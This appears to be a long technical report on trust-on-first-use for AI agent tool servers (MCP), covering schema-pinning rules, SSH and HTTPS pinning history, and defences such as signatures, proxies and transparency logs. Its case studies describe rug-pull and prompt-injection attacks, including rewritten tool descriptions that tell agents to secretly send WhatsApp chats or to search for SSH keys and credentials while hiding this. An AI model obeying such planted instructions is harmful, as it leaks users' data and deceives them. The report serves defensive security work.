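By default the rule treats every argument as if it could give the agent power, so a new `limit` on the number of search results prompts a question just as `shell` does. A client can reduce these questions with a list of arguments known to be harmless, but somebody has to write and maintain the list. Ameur and colleagues also tried judging arguments by their names, which lowered the count from 645 to 413. According to human labelers, a quarter of the arguments this method flagged were harmless, and it missed at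 least 40% of the powerful ones, including `saveScript`.

The human labelers confirmed at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with real authority, meaning one that decides what the tool acts on, where data goes or how code runs. A careful user would probably want to hear about these changes, though none is known to have been an attack. They make up under 4% of the changes that would prompt the user under a full pin and about 12% of those that would do so under SchemaCaps.

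In a test on 600 artificial schema changes, the first version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that widened the agent's authority. The corrected version missed none in that test or in a second set. It also asked for approval on 123 of the 270 harmless changes, though that proportion depends on how the researchers generated the changes. The check usually takes a few hundredths of a second, but in the worst case it delayed a call by 10.5 seconds.

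The most serious weakness of SchemaCaps is that it ignores descriptions, which is where an operator carrying out a rug pull would put an instruction to read the user's financial documents. Much of its advantage over the full pin comes from not prompting the user about the 807 changes to descriptions and titles alone. A client could cover both routes by using SchemaCaps for schemas and a plain hash for descriptions. It would then prompt the user at least about 1,450 times, which is fewer than the full pin's 2,004 but more than the schema pin.

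The counts come from popular packages that run on the user's machine, chosen for their importance rather than at random. They exclude remote servers, where an operator can change a definition without publishing a release. Two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 authority-widening changes that the name-based method flagged. Ameur and colleagues therefore present their figures as evidence that such changes occur and of the burden each rule imposes, not as a rate for all MCP servers.

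### How many refusals would be right

Almost all of these changes are presumably honest, which limits what a person's refusal can mean. The rates in the following example are invented, since nobody has measured them for tools. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is malicious, and that reviewers refuse 90% of malicious changes and 5% of honest ones. The share of refusals that hit a malicious change is

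(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018,

or under 2%. Of 100,000 changes, 100 would be malicious and reviewers would refuse 90 of them, along with 4,995 honest ones. The reviewers in this example are better than most of the people in the studies of fingerprints and browser warnings, and more than 98% of their refusals are still mistakes.

An estimate of one harmful change in 1,000 may be too high. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 registry servers for openly harmful instructions in tool descriptions and found none, so the true share of such servers is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That figure describes servers at one moment, not changes to them, and the search could not recognize disguised instructions. If 0.03% of changes were harmful, about one refusal in 200 would be justified.

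Refusing changes can be worthwhile even when few refusals are justified, because wrongly refusing an honest update and approving a malicious one do different amounts of harm. In the example, reviewers wrongly refuse about 55 honest updates for each malicious one they stop. If each wrong refusal takes ten minutes of somebody's time, the total is a little over nine hours. Reviewing takes longer, about 18 hours at one minute per change, because reviewers look at about 1,100 changes for every malicious one they refuse. A company protecting its cloud credentials might consider the combined 28 hours well spent, but a person who wants an agent to check the weather would not, and would probably start approving everything.

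The share of refusals that are justified is also a poor measure of how well reviewers perform. If reviewers get tired and refuse only 50% of malicious changes and 1% of honest ones, that share rises from 1.8% to 4.8%, even though they let through five times as many attacks.

Prompting users less often helps more reliably, as long as they are still prompted about malicious changes. If one change in 1,000 were malicious, Ameur and colleagues' set of 2,004 changes would contain about two malicious ones. If both widened a schema, SchemaCaps would prompt users about them and 643 non-malicious changes, and the share of refusals that were justified would rise from under 2% to about 5%. If both only rewrote descriptions, SchemaCaps would prompt users about neither, and every refusal would be a mistake.

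### Changes that a pin cannot show

All four rules compare definitions, but a tool's behavior can change while its definition or the agent's call stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's own MCP server, where an agent can create a code repository by sending only a name. Version 1.4.0 makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. If the operator returns to the older version after the agent has read the newer definition, a call meant to create a private repository will create a public one.

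In that case the two versions have different definitions, so a client that compared them at the right moment could notice. The same study found that the November and December 2025 releases of the project's reference Git server have the same relevant definition even though the server's handling changed, so comparing definitions would not reveal the change. SchemaCaps has a similar limit, since it asks about a changed default only when the schema declares the default.

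Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured how often real tools begin to answer differently. They fixed 16 published servers at exact versions and sent valid test requests to 59 read-only tools. They sent each request three times at the start to learn how much a tool's answers normally vary, then repeated the requests eleven times over the next eleven weeks. Each comparison gave a distance between 0, for identical answers, and 1.

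In less than three months, the answers from seven of the 59 tools (about 12%) changed by more than normal variation could explain, even though every server still reported the same version. The causes were mostly mundane. Three tools reported weather and air quality, which had changed. Another three changed after the researchers had to reinstall their servers. Those servers used an outside library to check input but did not specify which version, and reinstalling them brought in a version that worded its error messages differently.

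The seventh tool recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its answers and the original ones rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the documentation service the tool consults, but did not identify the exact cause.

None of this is evidence of malice. A changed answer shows only that something between the request and the reply changed, and the researchers know what changed for six of the seven tools. Unchanged answers don't prove that a tool is trustworthy, either. The requests went only to read-only tools, and ten of the tools classed as stable had answered every request with an error. A server that copied each request to a third party while returning the usual answer would also have looked stable.

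Three more tools appeared to change during the study, but Chen and colleagues set them aside as measurement artifacts. Two had never returned a proper answer. The third listed the folders it was allowed to read, and its answer changed because someone had renamed something on the researchers' computer. Anyone who monitors tools by comparing their answers over time would have to investigate such cases before dismissing them.

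The researchers used this method to build a check that in effect applies trust on first use to a tool's behavior. It records the tool's answers to up to 512 test requests while the tool is still trusted, then later sends a secret selection of the same requests and compares the answers. In an experiment with planted rug pulls, where the tools' behavior changed but their definitions did not, agents received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never reached the altered behavior. One performs calculations on stored tables of numbers, and its test requests asked about tables that didn't exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error.

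The full check needed 126,428 test requests for the 16 tasks. A simpler version, which only compares two answers for an exact match and sends at most 32 requests per check, needed 8,412 but left wrong values in eight tasks. Applied afterwards to the saved answers of the 59 real tools, the simpler check would have rejected four. Three of these were among the seven tools that had changed without any sign of malice, and the fourth had timed out.

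## Cases in which first-use trust failed

Nobody has measured how often trust on first use lets an attacker through, but companies and researchers have described several failures in enough detail to follow step by step. These cases show that such failures are possible and how they happen, but not how common they are, because people write up only the failures that somebody notices. Some of the cases affected real users, one is a flaw that researchers reported before anyone is known to have exploited it, and another is a staged demonstration.

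### GitHub's new host key

Many developers send code to GitHub over SSH. In March 2023, the company discovered that the private half of one of its SSH host keys had briefly appeared in a public repository, according to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023). The company thought somebody had published it by accident and had no reason to believe anyone had misused it. It replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March.

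Clients that had stored the old key then refused to connect and showed the same warning that an attack would have caused. Users whose clients relied on GitHub's host keys of other types noticed nothing. On a mailing list for developers of the Perl language, Dave Mitchell wrote that deleting the line from `known_hosts` would "fix" the problem, but asked whether GitHub had really changed its key or whether he was "seeing a genuine man-in-middle attack". Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, answered with a link to GitHub's announcement. Mitchell asked before overriding the warning, as users are meant to, but it is not known how many others deleted the line without checking.

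Clients that had stored GitHub's leaked SSH host key were at risk both before and after GitHub replaced it. Before the replacement, anyone who had copied the private key could have impersonated GitHub, and clients would have found a match with their stored key. Afterward, clients raised an alarm when they connected to the real GitHub. A client that never updated its record would refuse that connection but accept one from an impostor who held the leaked key. OpenSSH's procedure for planned key changes didn't help, because a leaked key can't safely be used to authenticate its replacement.

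GitHub told users to delete the old entry and add the new key, either by copying it from the announcement or by running a command that downloaded it from GitHub's website. Both methods relied on the website's certificate, the kind of outside evidence that Ylönen had lacked in 1995. Users who deleted the entry and accepted whatever key came next were again trusting an unchecked key on first use. Pham and Aura had warned about many people replacing a key at the same time and all expecting a warning.

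Automated programs could not ask a person whether to trust GitHub's new SSH host key. In the mailing-list thread *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, which Johnson (2023) started at Argonne National Laboratory, one participant reported receiving over 100 emails about failed jobs. Some jobs on GitHub's own automation service also failed because a component that fetches code relied on the old key. GitHub updated the current versions of that component, but users who had pinned it to one exact version, a common security precaution, had to update it themselves.

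Legitimate changes were still rare here, since GitHub replaced one key once. The incident instead strained the assumption that people respond soundly to a warning, because each user had to find out separately whether the alarm was false. GitHub had published a definite answer, which the operator of an unknown tool server could not credibly do.

### Websites that pinned themselves shut

With browser key pinning, software strictly enforced a stored record even though the other party changed often. Chrome had included built-in pins for Google's own sites since 2011, and these exposed several fraudulent certificates. HTTP Public Key Pinning, standardized in 2015, was meant to extend this protection to any site by letting browsers learn pins from the site itself.

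*Smashing Magazine*, a publication for web designers, used HTTP Public Key Pinning to tell browsers to accept only three listed keys for a year, according to Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*. In October 2016 the site's certificate was about to expire, so the staff obtained a new one with a new key, replaced the old key in the list with the new one, and switched over.

Returning visitors' browsers still held the old list of pinned keys, not the new one. The new certificate matched none of the keys on the old list, so those browsers refused to connect. Two of the three keys were on both lists, and a certificate that used either of them would have worked. Most returning visitors saw a security warning, and some saw a notice that they were offline. New visitors had no stored list and could still connect.

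The staff couldn't restore the old certificate because it had expired, so they needed a new certificate for the old key. The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree* credits the web host with keeping a copy of that key. The site was back after four days. Without the copy, some readers could have been locked out until their pins expired, up to a year later.

The assumption that legitimate change is rare was wrong. A website has to renew its certificate regularly, and security specialists encourage operators to replace the key at the same time. Helme, a security researcher who had promoted pinning and then gave it up in 2017, thought most sites that pinned their own keys would probably avoid this kind of accident by keeping them too long.

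Operators had to weigh protection against the risk of a lockout when choosing how long their pins would last. Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* compared three sites in March 2016. Pins lasted five minutes on GitHub, 15 days on Mozilla's support site, and a year on the image library Pixabay. GitHub's choice kept any lockout short but did not protect weekly visitors, while a mistake at Pixabay could have locked visitors out for a year.

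### Few sites used pins, and many used them wrongly

Kranch and Bonneau, in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air*, checked the million most popular websites in November 2014, five months before the pinning standard was final. They found 18 that tried to set learned pins, of which 12 did so securely. Five sites set lifetimes of ten minutes or less, and another pinned a key that appeared in none of its certificates.

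Adoption then grew but stayed very low. In March 2016, Netcraft found pins with 0.09% of all certificates, fewer than 4,100 in total, and more than a quarter of those had errors that stopped the pins from working. Helme later put the peak at about 3,500 of the million most popular sites. He received a worrying number of emails from people who had broken their sites or could not get browsers to accept their pins. Some sites' pins were so faulty that browsers ignored them, which Helme thought was lucky because nothing else protected those sites from a lockout. Part of the cause was Helme's own rating service, which reserved its top grade for sites that used pinning.

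Even correct pins could leave a site exposed. Kranch and Bonneau examined nine non-Google base domains (addresses such as example.com, without a subdomain) that had pins built into browsers. Five loaded scripts or similar content from unpinned addresses. An attacker with a false certificate for one of those addresses could replace the script and take control of the page, and the browser would detect no problem with the pinned connection. Pins on Twitter's and Facebook's main domains also failed to protect login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, because browsers would send them to unpinned subdomains.

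Both weaknesses come from comparing too little. The pin covered the page's own connection but not everything else that could affect the page, much like a hash that covers only part of a tool's definition.

### Hostile pins and the withdrawal of pinning

Learned pins also created a new attack. Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) describes an intruder who breaks into a website's server and tells visiting browsers to accept only keys that the intruder holds. The site appears to work normally while the server uses one of those keys. After the intruder removes the keys, those browsers reject the real site, even once the owner has recovered the server. The intruder can then demand money for one of the keys.

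When a browser stores a site's pin, it treats whoever controls the site at that moment as the rightful owner. If an intruder is in control, the browser keeps the intruder's pin even after the owner regains control. Similarly, a client that has pinned a harmful tool description continues to trust it.

The attack threatened sites that had never used pinning. In August 2016, Helme found pins on only 375 of the million most popular sites, but an intruder could set them on any of the others. Early drafts of the standard required browsers to see the same pins over a period of time before fully enforcing them. The final version dropped that rule and suggested that browsers cap a pin's lifetime at 60 days.

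Chrome's developers proposed removing learned pins in October 2017. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017) cited low adoption, the risk of making a site unusable and the risk of hostile pins. Palmer also warned that mistaken pinning errors could produce "error fatigue rather than user safety". Lockouts had happened, but Palmer knew of no confirmed or even rumored case of hostile pinning.

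One participant in the discussion objected that two years was too short a trial for a security measure that might take ten or fifteen to spread. Others pointed out that the proposed substitute, public logs of certificates, lets an owner discover a false certificate but doesn't stop an attacker from using it in the meantime. Chrome removed learned pins in version 72 for the reasons Palmer had given (Chrome for Developers, *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72*). Firefox removed them in its own version 72. By then, Helme's count had fallen to about 650 sites.

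Firefox kept its built-in pins after dropping the learned ones, and Chrome's developers had planned to keep theirs for a while too. Built-in pins had a short list of participants that someone was responsible for maintaining, whereas anyone could use learned pins, including intruders and operators who didn't understand them.

False alarms should be easier to recover from in tool approval than in HTTP pinning. A browser gave a locked-out reader no way to accept the new key, whereas an agent client can show the user a changed tool definition and ask whether to approve it. A user at a screen would only have to answer an extra prompt. An unattended agent is more like the automated jobs that failed when GitHub changed its key, since a strict check would stop its work until someone checked it.

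### A demonstration with WhatsApp

In April 2025, in a demonstration that harmed nobody, the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to two tool servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, had a single tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) gives the tool's description at installation as "Get a random fact of the day."

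The second time the server started, it sent a different description under the same name, and the client did not ask for approval again. The new description instructed the agent to send every WhatsApp message to a particular phone number, to add the user's earlier chats because a "proxy" needed them, and not to mention any of this to the user. The agent followed these instructions and sent the chat history to the researchers' number without calling the fact tool.

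The client, the code editor Cursor, asked the user to approve each message before sending it. The prompt showed an unfamiliar phone number and what appeared to be the message "Hi". The chat history was on the same line, but the user had to scroll right to see it. Approving every call is supposed to make the initial approval matter less, but this prompt displayed too little for a user to judge the call.

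Trust on first use failed here because the client did not compare the tool's current description with the first one at every later contact. A client that had stored the first description would have noticed the second. Invariant Labs also managed a smaller theft without a malicious server, which no check on tool definitions would have stopped. The researchers sent the target a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent read it and leaked the user's contacts. They had to adapt the text first and found this attack somewhat harder.

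The demonstration showed that the attack worked on a real client at the time. Invariant Labs did not report how often it succeeded, and a newer model might refuse the instructions. The researchers played both the attacker and the user who installed the server, so the demonstration does not show how easily an attacker could persuade a stranger to install it.

### Cursor's saved approvals

Cursor can also start tool servers listed in a project's configuration file. Each entry has a name, a command and the command's arguments. Developers on the same project often share its files through a common repository, so one developer's change to this file reaches everyone else.

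Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* (the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) that Cursor asked the user to approve each of these entries the first time it appeared. After that, Cursor identified the entry by name alone.

Researchers at the security company Check Point added an entry to a Cursor project with a harmless command that only printed text. A second user opened the project and approved the entry. The researchers then kept the entry's name but replaced its command with one that gave them remote control of the user's computer. Cursor ran the new command without asking or showing the user anything unusual, and ran it again each time the user opened the project.

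As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the client did not make the comparison that trust on first use requires at every later contact. Here, however, the attacker did not operate a tool server and needed only write access to the shared repository or access to the file on the victim's machine. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. Tenable, another security company, said that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

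Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and they released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version. Approval now applied to an entry's exact contents instead of its name, so any change, even an added space, caused Cursor to request approval again.

This is the strictest kind of rule, and it suits a short command that rarely changes. However, if an approved entry runs a script stored in the same repository, an attacker could change the script without changing the entry. The entry also stays the same when a tool server sends new definitions, so the repair would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

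### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a developer unconnected with Postmark, a service companies use to send email, published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

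Users saw nothing wrong, because their emails still went out normally. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, the developer didn't answer and deleted the package from npm. That stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept forwarding email until somebody removed them.

Accounts differ on whether this package became harmful after users had trusted it or was bad from the start. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a review dated April 2026, takes the second view and describes it as "a compromised package on first install". Koi's report partly supports both views. The harmful code arrived in version 1.0.16, after people had begun to use the package, so users who updated from 1.0.15 had trusted it before it changed. But anyone whose first version was 1.0.16 got the harmful code immediately. Koi also found that the publisher was an impostor from the first version, having copied code from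 Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name.

The package was also harmless for a much shorter time than Koi's account suggests. Koi warned of tools that are legitimate "for months" before they turn malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that the developer first published the package on 15 September and released the harmful version, 1.0.16, two days later. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives the same date for that version and reports about 1,640 downloads before the package disappeared.

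Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. At a steady rate, the package's 1,640 downloads would have taken just under eight days. The package was harmless for only the first two of those days, so about a quarter of the downloads would have been safe. The real rate was surely uneven, but the package was probably already harmful when most users first installed it.

Koi's estimate of the damage is less reliable. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organizations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. This put the total at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but Koi had no measurements to support either guess and named no victim.

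Users believed at first contact that they were dealing with Postmark, but the package wasn't Postmark's. Those who updated also wrongly assumed that the new version would behave acceptably because it came from the same publisher. A check at first contact could have worked, because users could have asked Postmark whether the package was its own, much as they can ask an administrator to confirm an SSH fingerprint.

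### A live campaign in August 2026

As of 19 April 2026, PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim of a changed tool definition in production. It knew of a working demonstration and academic descriptions of the threat, but of no confirmed attack on real users. Four months later, researchers found a server on the public Internet that changed its tool definitions.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), an analysis for Pillar Security, describes a server called productivity-suite with one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it. After a client's third tool call, the server began to send that client different tool descriptions and prompts (ready-made instructions that a server can offer alongside its tools). These contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user. Pillar's researchers triggered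 the change with harmless requests and matched the result to the server's public source code.

The attacker in the earlier example waited weeks, but this one needed only three calls. A reviewer who read the descriptions and tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong, while someone using the server for real work would have passed that limit within minutes. The attacker included the two harmless tools to get the server through first contact.

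The campaign spread through pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. On 10 August, one GitHub account sent 23 of them to unrelated projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two proposed the server for public directories. If maintainers had accepted one of the 17 configuration changes, people who worked on that project could have encountered the server as part of a familiar repository, as in the Cursor case.

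When Pillar checked, no project had merged any of the 23 pull requests through GitHub's usual process. Maintainers or others had closed 19, and four were still open. Pillar did not name anyone whose agent had followed the harmful instructions. In this case somebody built a rug pull and tried to distribute it, which goes further than a demonstration, but the known attempts failed before any user had approved the server.

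### Which records would have helped

In each of the four tool-server cases, the outcome depends on what the client had stored when the user gave approval.

| Case | Exact command or address | Hash of tool definitions | Operator's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Cursor flaw | Caught | Too late | Too late |
| postmark-mcp update | Prevented if the command fixes the package version | Missed | Missed |
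| Deadbugz | Missed | Caught for tools, missed for prompts | Missed |

"Too late" means that the new command has already run by the time the client can request the program's definitions or key. For postmark-mcp, a command pinned to version 1.0.15 would have kept running that version, but a user who first installed 1.0.16 would have pinned the harmful version. A hash would have detected Deadbugz only if the client requested the tool list again and compared it, and the hash would need to cover prompts as well as tools.

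A record of the operator's key, the closest equivalent to SSH's record, would not by itself have caught the attacks in time. The postmark-mcp developer and the operator of productivity-suite were the attackers, so their keys would have matched at every contact. Users could have exposed the postmark-mcp developer at the start if they had compared the key with one that Postmark had published.

### Whether anyone has been harmed

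PolicyLayer's finding still seems to hold in December 2026, since none of the incidents above involves a named production victim of a changed tool definition. This does not cover harm from changed code. The postmark-mcp package reached real users and changed what their email tool did without changing its definition. Fogel mentions a second such package, also reported by Koi, that began as a working command tool and later received a malicious update.

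Some writers count more cases. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026) refers to five "real production incidents" in 2025 and 2026. Waxell sells protection against such attacks, and it counts changes to a tool's behavior, as well as to its definition, as rug pulls. Its five incidents could therefore include postmark-mcp, and they would contradict PolicyLayer only if one involved a changed definition and a named victim.

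The lack of named victims is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Koi noticed postmark-mcp because npm distributes its packages publicly and a scanner could compare one version with the next. Pillar could read the source code of the Deadbugz server. Outsiders can do neither with a private remote server, so nobody could show afterwards that a tool had changed unless a customer's client had kept the old definitions.

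## Designs that repair trust on first use

A client that stores the tool definitions its user approved can detect when a server changes them, and some products now do this. Other designs give the user better evidence at first contact, make changes visible to outsiders, or limit what a tool can do after approval. Each design repairs one or two of the five assumptions. Many require someone to answer a question, so a client that combines several designs asks the same person more often.

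### Adding the missing comparison

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* describes mcp-context-protector, a program that relays messages between an agent client and a tool server. It acts as an ordinary MCP server to the client, so it works with any client and server without changes to either.

When a user adds a server, the program at first blocks everything, including the tool descriptions. The user reads the server's instructions (general text that a server can send for the model) and its tool and parameter descriptions in a command-line window. If the user approves them, the program saves a copy, lets the agent use the server, and compares whatever the server sends later with that copy. If the server adds a tool or changes a tool's description or parameters, the program withholds that tool. If the server's instructions change, the program blocks the whole server.

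This order closes a gap in ordinary clients, which may give the model a tool's description before the user has approved anything. Trail of Bits calls an attack through that text "line jumping", because it can work even if the agent never calls the malicious server's tools. The program also makes terminal control codes visible during the review, since attackers can use them to hide text from a person at a terminal while the model still receives it.

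The program blocks changed text by design, but Trail of Bits doesn't report how many harmful changes reviewers catch. Like any tool that records definitions, it would have caught the WhatsApp demonstration but not the postmark-mcp update. It has to start a local server to obtain the definitions, so code that does damage on startup runs before the user has read anything.

The scanner mcp-scan has the same problem. Snyk, the security company that now publishes it as Agent Scan, warns that scanning a configuration file runs the commands in it, and recommends scanning untrusted servers in an isolated environment. The earlier versions that pinned descriptions compared them only during a scan, so a harmful description could be added and removed between two scans without being detected. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan*, the tool contacted servers "only when explicitly called".

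Those versions also used MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can construct two different texts with the same hash. This weakness matters more here than in many other uses because the operator writes both texts in a rug pull. The construction leaves a run of meaningless characters in each text, which a reader might notice but comparing their hashes would not reveal. Snyk's description of Agent Scan doesn't list pinning as a feature or explain why version 0.4.6 removed it, and Ameur and colleagues don't give a reason either.

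Vercel took a different approach in its AI SDK, a library for building agent applications. One function records a hash of each tool's description, input schema and title when the developer decides to trust a server, and another compares later definitions with that record. The developer has to call both functions, store the record and decide how to handle a mismatch. The release note doesn't list annotations among the recorded fields, so a tool could probably gain a read-only marking without causing a mismatch.

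A developer can also copy a server's tool definitions into the application's own source code. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a program that does this. The agent sees only the copies, though its calls still go to the original server. ChatGPT's stored tool lists, which administrators refresh by hand, seem to work similarly.

Freezing definitions means fewer questions, because nobody has to consider a new version until they want it. But the frozen copy can become wrong. For example, if GitHub's server went back to its older default, an agent with the frozen text would still expect private repositories.

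### Better evidence at first contact

The SSH standards let a server's operator strengthen a user's first connection by publishing the host key's fingerprint in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates internet names into addresses. If the user has turned this option on, OpenSSH looks up the fingerprint when connecting to an unknown server and compares it with the server's key, so the user doesn't have to.

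An attacker who can divert an SSH connection may also be able to forge an ordinary DNS answer, so clients may rely on a fingerprint published in DNS only if they can authenticate it. They normally do this through DNSSEC, which lets domain owners sign their DNS entries.

Neef and Wisiol measured how many operators do this by checking a list of popular domains and, over 26 days starting in December 2021, the names in newly issued web certificates.

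| | Popular domains | Names from certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Names checked | 953,147 | about 136.5 million |
| Had published fingerprints | 105 | 17,672 |
| SSH server answered | 72 | 11,524 |
| At least one fingerprint matched | 63 | 10,378 |
| Matched and signed with DNSSEC | 28 | 3,896 |

About nine in ten of the servers that answered had a key matching a published fingerprint, so most operators who used the system had set it up at least partly right. But a server usually has several keys, and at most about half of the domains had a full match. Clients aren't supposed to rely on unsigned fingerprints, and only 44% of the matching popular domains and 38% of the others had signed their entries.

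Roughly one domain name in 10,000 had published fingerprints. That figure understates how much the system was used, since many domains have no SSH server that outsiders can reach. Neef and Wisiol also cite a count of nearly 21 million SSH services on the internet in May 2022. They found matching fingerprints at 14,515 addresses, about 0.07% of that count, although their lists of names can't have covered every server. OpenSSH had supported the system for nearly 20 years by then, but leaves it off by default.

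Organizations with many SSH servers can use host certificates instead. An administrator acts as the certification authority and signs each server's host key, and clients store only the public half of the signing key. The client doesn't prompt users to approve a host key at first contact or after an administrator replaces one, because each key comes with a certificate the client can check. Each client still has to obtain the public half of the signing key safely once, and an intruder who steals the private half can impersonate every server in the organization.

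Perspectives, a system that Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig presented in 2008, requires nothing from the server's operator. Computers called notaries, in different parts of the internet, regularly contact servers and record the keys they see. When a client meets an unknown or changed key, it queries several notaries for the key they have recorded and how long they have seen it. An attacker on a café's wireless network can send a false key to its customers but not to notaries elsewhere, so the notaries report a different key. If every notary has seen the new key for a week, the operator probably changed the key. An attacker close to the server can send the false key to all the notaries too. Somebody also has to pay for the notaries, and users have to trust them with a record of which servers people visit.

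Notaries could reveal a remote tool server's operator who sends a harmful definition to only one customer. They would have to receive the same definitions as an ordinary user, which is often impossible because the operator of a server that requires a login can recognize a notary's account. The Deadbugz server rewrote its descriptions only after a client's third tool call, so a notary that only requested the tool list would have found nothing wrong.

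Metere applies something like the certificate approach to tool servers. A server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address, stating its identity, its publisher and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. The client has a list of signers its organization trusts, with the highest level that each may vouch for. Before the first tool call, it checks that:

- the document is for a tool server, and its signature is valid;
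- the signer is on the list, has not expired and may vouch for the stated level;
- the level is high enough for the data involved;
- the document covers the address the client has reached, if it names any addresses.

In strict mode the client refuses a server that fails any check. In the permissive mode it only warns.

The first contact then depends on a signer's earlier decision instead of the judgment of a user busy with other work. A company could make its own security team the signer. The signer can still be wrong about the server, and a malicious operator who behaves well during the review would pass.

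Metere used a language model to generate 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the client refused them all. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the refusals followed from the design. The client accepts only exact names from a fixed list, and the model had no trusted signing key. A much smaller set of tests found a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't tie a document to the server it was issued for, so an attacker could have copied a valid document to another server. The document can now name the addresses where it is valid, but a signer may leave them out.

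The design also has practical gaps. Google's email server, which prompted it, publishes no such document, so Metere's client relies on a locally signed description of that server. The document has no expiry date of its own, and Metere leaves revoking compromised signing keys to future work. Metere also lists submitting the design to MCP's maintainers as future work, though the paper's acknowledgements cite a companion proposal by number.

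### Why a valid signature does not stop a rug pull

Metere's signature covers a statement about the server, while ETDI, proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, uses a signature for each tool definition. The provider signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions together, and the client checks the signature with the provider's public key, which might come with the client software or from a trusted registry. This makes it hard to impersonate a known provider, because someone who copies a famous tool's definition can't produce the provider's signature for a changed version.

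The signature doesn't help if the provider is the attacker, because the provider can sign a harmful description with the usual key and the client will correctly find the signature valid. Similarly, a stored operator's key didn't reveal the rewritten wallpaper tool.

ETDI therefore protects against the operator with a separate rule that the client must ask the user again about every new version. The client also compares hashes and asks again if the text has changed under an old version number. A client that checked signatures but silently installed new signed versions, as many programs do with their own updates, would accept the harmful description.

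The rule doesn't cover old versions. An earlier release still has a valid signature, so an attacker could resend it to bring back a flaw that the provider has fixed. Shen and colleagues call this a version rollback attack. ETDI's sample procedure detects an older version but lets the client choose whether to allow it, warn about it or block it. Blocking is safest, but it would also stop honest providers from returning to an older release when a new one is faulty.

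Bhatt and colleagues also try to cover changes to how a tool works that don't alter its definition. A provider can include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its underlying service accepts. If the contract changes, the hash changes, and the client asks the user to approve a new version. But the provider supplies the hash, and a dishonest provider can leave it unchanged. Even an accurate hash would miss the attack in their wallpaper example, because a program that also searches the Documents folder can accept the same requests as before.

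Bhatt and colleagues built a demonstration of ETDI on MCP's Python developer kit. They argue from its design that it is secure, but they did not measure its security. They list several obstacles to adoption, including managing keys and writing re-approval prompts that people can understand. Trail of Bits adds that ETDI requires changes from both client and server developers, while a program that sits between clients and servers requires none.

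### Letting outsiders see changes

A dishonest operator benefits if it can change a tool without anyone else seeing. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, addresses a similar problem on the web. Certification authorities sometimes signed certificates for the wrong party, and the website's owner had no way of finding out. Authorities now submit certificates to public, append-only logs, which owners can monitor for certificates they never requested. Since 2018, Chrome has required newly issued public certificates to be logged.

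Each log is a tree of hashes, with one hash at the top that depends on every entry. To prove that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries, the log's operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes (about 30 for a billion entries), and anyone can use them to recompute the top one. If the operator deleted or altered an old entry, the top hash would no longer be consistent with the one that outsiders had saved. The system works at a very large scale; Neef and Wisiol used these logs as their second source of names and collected roughly 600 million in 26 days, many of them repeats.

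A log of tool definitions could work in much the same way. The client would refuse any definition that wasn't in the log, so an operator who wanted to send a harmful description to one company would have to publish it where researchers could find it. The log would also preserve old definitions, which the official MCP registry doesn't hold.

Such a log would be harder to monitor than the one for certificates. A website's owner can recognize a certificate they didn't request, but the owner of a harmful tool definition is the person who added it, so someone else has to review it. The log also wouldn't reveal changes to a tool's code. Companies might not want to publish descriptions of their internal tools, but they could log only the hashes, which would prove that everyone received the same text without revealing it.

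Shen and colleagues list the lack of such logs as a weakness of MCP and recommend a permanent record of all tool changes. Ameur and colleagues mention such a log as the remedy for a server that shows different definitions to different clients, but their own prototype keeps a signed record of its decisions only on the user's machine. Metere suggests a public log as one possible basis for deciding which signers to trust.

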